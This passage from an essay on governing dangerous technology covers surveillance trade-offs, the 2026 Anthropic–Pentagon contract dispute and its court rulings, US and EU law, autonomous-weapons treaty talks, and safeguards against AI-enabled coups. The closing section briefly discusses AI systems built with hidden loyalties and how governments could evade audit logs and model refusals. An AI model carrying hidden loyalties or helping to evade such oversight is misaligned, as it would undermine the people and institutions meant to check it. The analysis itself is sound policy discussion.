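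*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses *defensive acceleration*, or speeding up technologies that protect people. Against a pandemic, these include vaccines, disease monitoring and air filters. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures must prevent more than two-thirds of infections to make the outbreak shrink. If each would infect six, they must prevent more than five-sixths.

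Air filters work whether a pathogen came from a terrorist, a government or an animal, and a dictator cannot use them to find dissidents. But governments must install defences almost everywhere before an attack, while an attacker may need only one release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also points out that defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If anyone could make a bomb of that kind at home, no known defence would protect cities from it.

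Ćirković proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers can identify "black balls" (civilisation-destroying inventions) in advance and avoid the branches that lead to them. He compares this to a good mechanic, who knows which car parts are likely to fail without monitoring them all. Mechanics learn this from thousands of past failures, but no one has seen an invention destroy a civilisation. A good map would also help attackers find dangerous technologies, so its makers might have to keep the most important parts secret.

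Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before the surveillance system operates and each decision-maker sees only the information they need. Suppose five bodies must all consent and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant's control. If these events are independent, the chance that the tyrant controls all five is one in 100,000. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that a coup captures all five together, the overall risk is about 1 per cent. Requiring unanimous consent also lets any one body block an urgent search. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how to design surveillance with minimal risk of abuse as an open research question.

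In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any public camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought cameras would spread whatever the law said, so he wanted ordinary people to be able to use them to watch the powerful.

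The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that equal information does not give people equal power. A police officer can use a citizen's name to arrest them, but a citizen who knows the officer's name can only complain. There is evidence for both Brin's view and Schneier's. In 2020 a teenager filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd, and a court later convicted the officer of murder. The leaked documents from Xinjiang embarrassed China's government, but no Chinese court used them to punish the people responsible. Public viewing therefore works best where courts and elections are strong. Brin's open cameras would also do little to find a secret laboratory, and they could help the intolerant majority that Bostrom worries about.

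### Weighing catastrophe against lock-in

A simple comparison shows how the choice depends on the two main risks. Let

- *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without the surveillance system,
- *r* the share of that risk the system would remove,
- *C* the harm of a catastrophe,
- *q* the probability of permanent tyranny that the system would add,
- *L* the harm of permanent tyranny, and
- *K* the system's everyday costs, including lost privacy.

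The system is worth building if

*p* × *r* × *C* > *q* × *L* + *K*.

If *K* is small enough to ignore, the highest acceptable value of *q* is *p* × *r* × *C* ÷ *L*.

Comparing *L* with *C* requires a moral judgement as well as a forecast. Humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people but perhaps not from a permanent tyranny, so many people would consider the tyranny far worse. Those who think life under the tyranny would still be worth living may disagree, especially if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

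Universal surveillance should also be compared with the narrower measures rather than with doing nothing. If those measures already remove a share *s* of the risk while adding almost no danger of tyranny, *r* − *s* replaces *r*. The table assumes that universal surveillance removes half the risk and, in the last column, that narrower measures would remove 30 per cent of it.

| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Highest acceptable *q* if tyranny is as bad as catastrophe | If tyranny is ten times as bad | If it is ten times as bad and narrower measures are available |
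|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 1% |

If the system halved a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, even someone who thought permanent tyranny and the catastrophe equally bad should reject it if it added more than half a percentage point to the chance of tyranny. Caplan guessed that a single world state would have a 25 per cent chance of leading to a very long tyranny. If he was right and universal surveillance required such a state, the catastrophe would have to be at least about 50 per cent likely to justify it. If the tyranny were ten times as bad as the catastrophe, no probability would be high enough.

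The comparison can also favour surveillance. If a catastrophe would have a 10 per cent chance of causing permanent tyranny, and tyranny is ten times as bad, this doubles the expected harm of the catastrophe and so doubles the acceptable *q*. If Bostrom is right that a careful project could replace a more dangerous one, *q* could be negative. If someone had already published an easy method for killing billions, *p* might be close to 100 per cent, and many people who now oppose universal surveillance would reasonably accept it.

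Before such a discovery, nobody knows *p* or *q* to within a factor of ten, so no government can honestly claim that the calculation requires universal monitoring. The narrower measures are easier to justify because they add little to *q*, but they may fail against a black ball that leaves no time to build anything else.

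## Limits set by courts, contracts and treaties

The chance that these tools lead to tyranny depends partly on who can stop a government from misusing them. Contracts, laws and treaties all set some limits. The events of 2026 tested several of these limits, but they did not test the hardest case, in which a government openly ignores its own courts.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on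 facts neither side disputed.

The prohibitions were weaker than the later dispute suggests, because they existed only in a contract. Once Claude Gov was installed, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into it, change it or switch it off. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it disagreed.

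Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract allow any lawful use. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

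Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military work. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March.

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that its terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also accused it of wanting the power to approve military operations. He later said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander who needs an answer within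 minutes would have good reason to object.

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. According to extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but may not let them direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract's limits. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon thus accepted a limit on weapons that repeated its existing rules, after Anthropic had asked for one that went beyond them.

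### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws that have to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court's reasoning that Anthropic risked only "relatively contained" financial harm, while a suspension would mean judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

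Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say "we are very close here". She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and that nobody really feared sabotage.

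On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The table compares the two rulings, drawing on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

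| | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural errors | Harmful | Harmless |
| Result | A permanent injunction against the wider ban | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from contractors' Pentagon work |

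Both results can stand because the laws differ. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and other federal agencies may still use Claude. But the two courts disagreed about the government's motive in the same events.

The appeals court's reading of the law could affect other companies. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority took that word to include arranging or controlling how the product works, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By that definition, a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply-chain risk. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented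 and thought the majority had stretched the word beyond what Congress intended.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

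### Whether a company should set such limits

The main objection to company limits is democratic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief arguing that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and a future head might set limits for worse reasons than Amodei's.

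Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company need not sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Its engineers also know more than most officials about how the model fails. Where the law has not been updated for AI, a promise to use it lawfully excludes very little. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, were among those who supported Anthropic in court (docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta later backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

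Both sides have a point, because a company can restrict a government's use of its AI in two ways. It can state its limits before the sale, which leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. If it could instead switch off an army's AI in the middle of a war, it would hold a power over the state that nobody elected it to have, and could use that power to help a coup. Anthropic's two prohibitions were limits of the first kind, though requiring a call in real time for exceptions came closer to the second.

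Such limits are also weak because the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever it liked. Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to the issue. It could delay a government that wanted to use AI for mass surveillance, but could not stop it once a rival agreed to help.

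### What American law leaves open

In the United States, a promise to stay within the law still allows a good deal of surveillance. The Supreme Court's *Carpenter* ruling limits how police can obtain location records from phone companies, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 prevents those companies from simply giving such records to the government. But agencies can buy location data that brokers get from apps. Government lawyers argue that buying data that any company could buy is not a search, and *Carpenter* did not address purchases.

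In a report that the government released in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence wrote that data for sale now covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only by targeting particular people.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Congress passed a law that year to stop brokers from selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries, but the law left the US government free to keep buying it. Montana restricted such purchases by its own agencies in 2025. OpenAI's amended contract is therefore stricter than federal law on this point, but it covers only OpenAI's models.

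The main rule on weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a human must approve each attack, although people often read it that way. Commanders could meet the standard by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to activate an autonomous weapon.

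A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The defense secretary can rewrite the directive without Congress's consent, though a 2023 law requires him to tell Congress within 30 days of a change. The directive does not bind police forces.

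Other laws limit the use of the military at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids federal troops to enforce civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution authorises it. The Insurrection Act is a large exception that gives the president wide discretion to send troops against unrest. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy National Guard soldiers in Chicago under a different law while the case continued, and he soon announced their withdrawal. The limit depended on him complying, because federal courts have no troops, and the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

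### The European Union's AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use these tools to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow the practice, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

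The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Its rules are looser for searching recordings after an event, although a government could use such searches to identify everyone who attended a protest the day before.

A larger gap is that the Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. An intelligence service could therefore run a system that the Act would forbid the police to use. If the police then used the same system against ordinary crime, the Act would apply to that use.

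Other European law covers part of the gap. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that governments that make phone companies keep everyone's records cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. The court still allowed governments to order this for a limited time when they face a serious threat, if a court or independent body can review the order.

Hungary soon tested the AI Act with a law passed in March 2025, which made it easier to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events. Attending was a minor offence, far less serious than the crimes for which the Act permits live identification, and civil liberties groups argued that the law breached the Act. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway. The European Commission can take a member state to court and seek fines, but this usually takes years, so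 nobody outside Hungary could have stopped the police from using facial recognition at the march.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its 128 parties agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument, according to HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

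The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The experts may recommend a binding protocol, A News reports, but the parties could settle for a political declaration. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the final text says "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties also have to decide which weapons to ban and which only to regulate. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that before the conference, the experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had not settled its legal status.

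NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting treaty negotiations. According to HeadTopics, about 100 countries support adopting binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Countries that have the technology don't want to be restricted, and the United States and Russia have long argued that the existing law of war is enough. American officials have also said that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

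The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers can block what most countries want. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would not bind the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

Even a binding protocol might do little to stop a ruler from using such weapons at home. The convention, as amended in 2001, covers wars between states and civil wars but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. By default, a protocol would not apply to police drones over a demonstration. The parties can give a new protocol a wider scope, but governments have often kept police powers out of arms treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against rioters.

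If a treaty prohibited only the use of autonomous weapons in war, a government could keep them and use them against its citizens. A ban on making or owning autonomous weapons that target people would leave it with none to use this way. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, as well as unpredictable ones. None of these proposals would restrict surveillance, because it is not a weapon.

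Compliance with any of these versions would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could make its drones autonomous by changing their software after the inspectors left. Countries can also withdraw from treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban treaty because they feared Russia.

### Safeguards that people have proposed

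Several safeguards would limit what a ruler or company could do with these tools. The table shows who might enforce each one and how a government determined to ignore it could respond.

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | A legislature that controls spending | Drop or punish any supplier that refuses |
| Divided command of drones | Rival commanders, regional governments, courts | Replace the commanders or merge their forces |
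| Audit logs of orders given to AI | Courts, legislators, outside inspectors | Withhold the logs or use an unlogged system |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Nobody has to, once an army has installed it | Retrain or replace the model |
| Outside checks for hidden loyalties | Governments, against companies | Appoint obedient inspectors |

**Suppliers.** Having several suppliers protects a country much better against a company than against its own government. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of an army's drones, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least three have done so is less than 1 per cent. But if a president wants AI for an illegal purpose and needs only one willing supplier, having more suppliers makes his task easier. If each supplier independently has an even chance of refusing, he fails half the time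 with one supplier but only 3 per cent of the time with five.

A company also has little independence if a refusal can ruin it. Hegseth's original order would have ended Anthropic's business with every military contractor. Lin's injunction against that order may therefore do more to protect future refusals than a ruling on the Pentagon's own purchases could.

The United States already partly divides command, because state governors normally control the National Guard. However, the president can take control of the Guard under certain laws, as he did in 2025. A legislature could give separate commanders control of different drones and require two of them to approve any domestic use. If the president dismissed one of them, someone would still have to refuse to comply, so the commanders would need both the legal right and the means to keep the president out of their systems.

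An *audit log* records who gave an AI system each instruction and what the system did. To make tampering visible, software can give each entry a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so an inspector who kept a copy of the latest code can tell whether the log has been altered. This method doesn't prevent a government from withholding the log.

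On 23 November 2026, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records of Project Meridian, an advisory panel on military technology. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had called a formal order unnecessary, but the judge did not think its assurances were enough. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* notes that Trump has also directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work. Legislators who want an AI company's logs might therefore meet resistance from the White House as well as the company. Logs are also useful mainly after the event, which may be too late in a coup that takes days.

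AI that refuses unlawful orders is in principle compatible with a contract for all lawful uses, but the model might refuse orders that the Pentagon considers lawful. The appeals court let the Pentagon exclude a supplier partly because its model refused tasks that officials wanted done. A company that chose on its own to build AI that refuses unlawful orders would risk the same treatment. Congress could remove that risk by requiring military AI to refuse such orders, but the 2023 directive does not require it.

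Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends using several of these safeguards together. It also recommends that AI companies disclose what their systems can do, share access to powerful models with several institutions, and let outsiders test the systems for hidden loyalties. A government can impose all these measures on a company through licences and contracts, but no higher authority can impose them on a government. Whether a government follows them depends on legislators, judges, officers and engineers who insist on them, and an army that had replaced its soldiers with machines would have fewer such officers.
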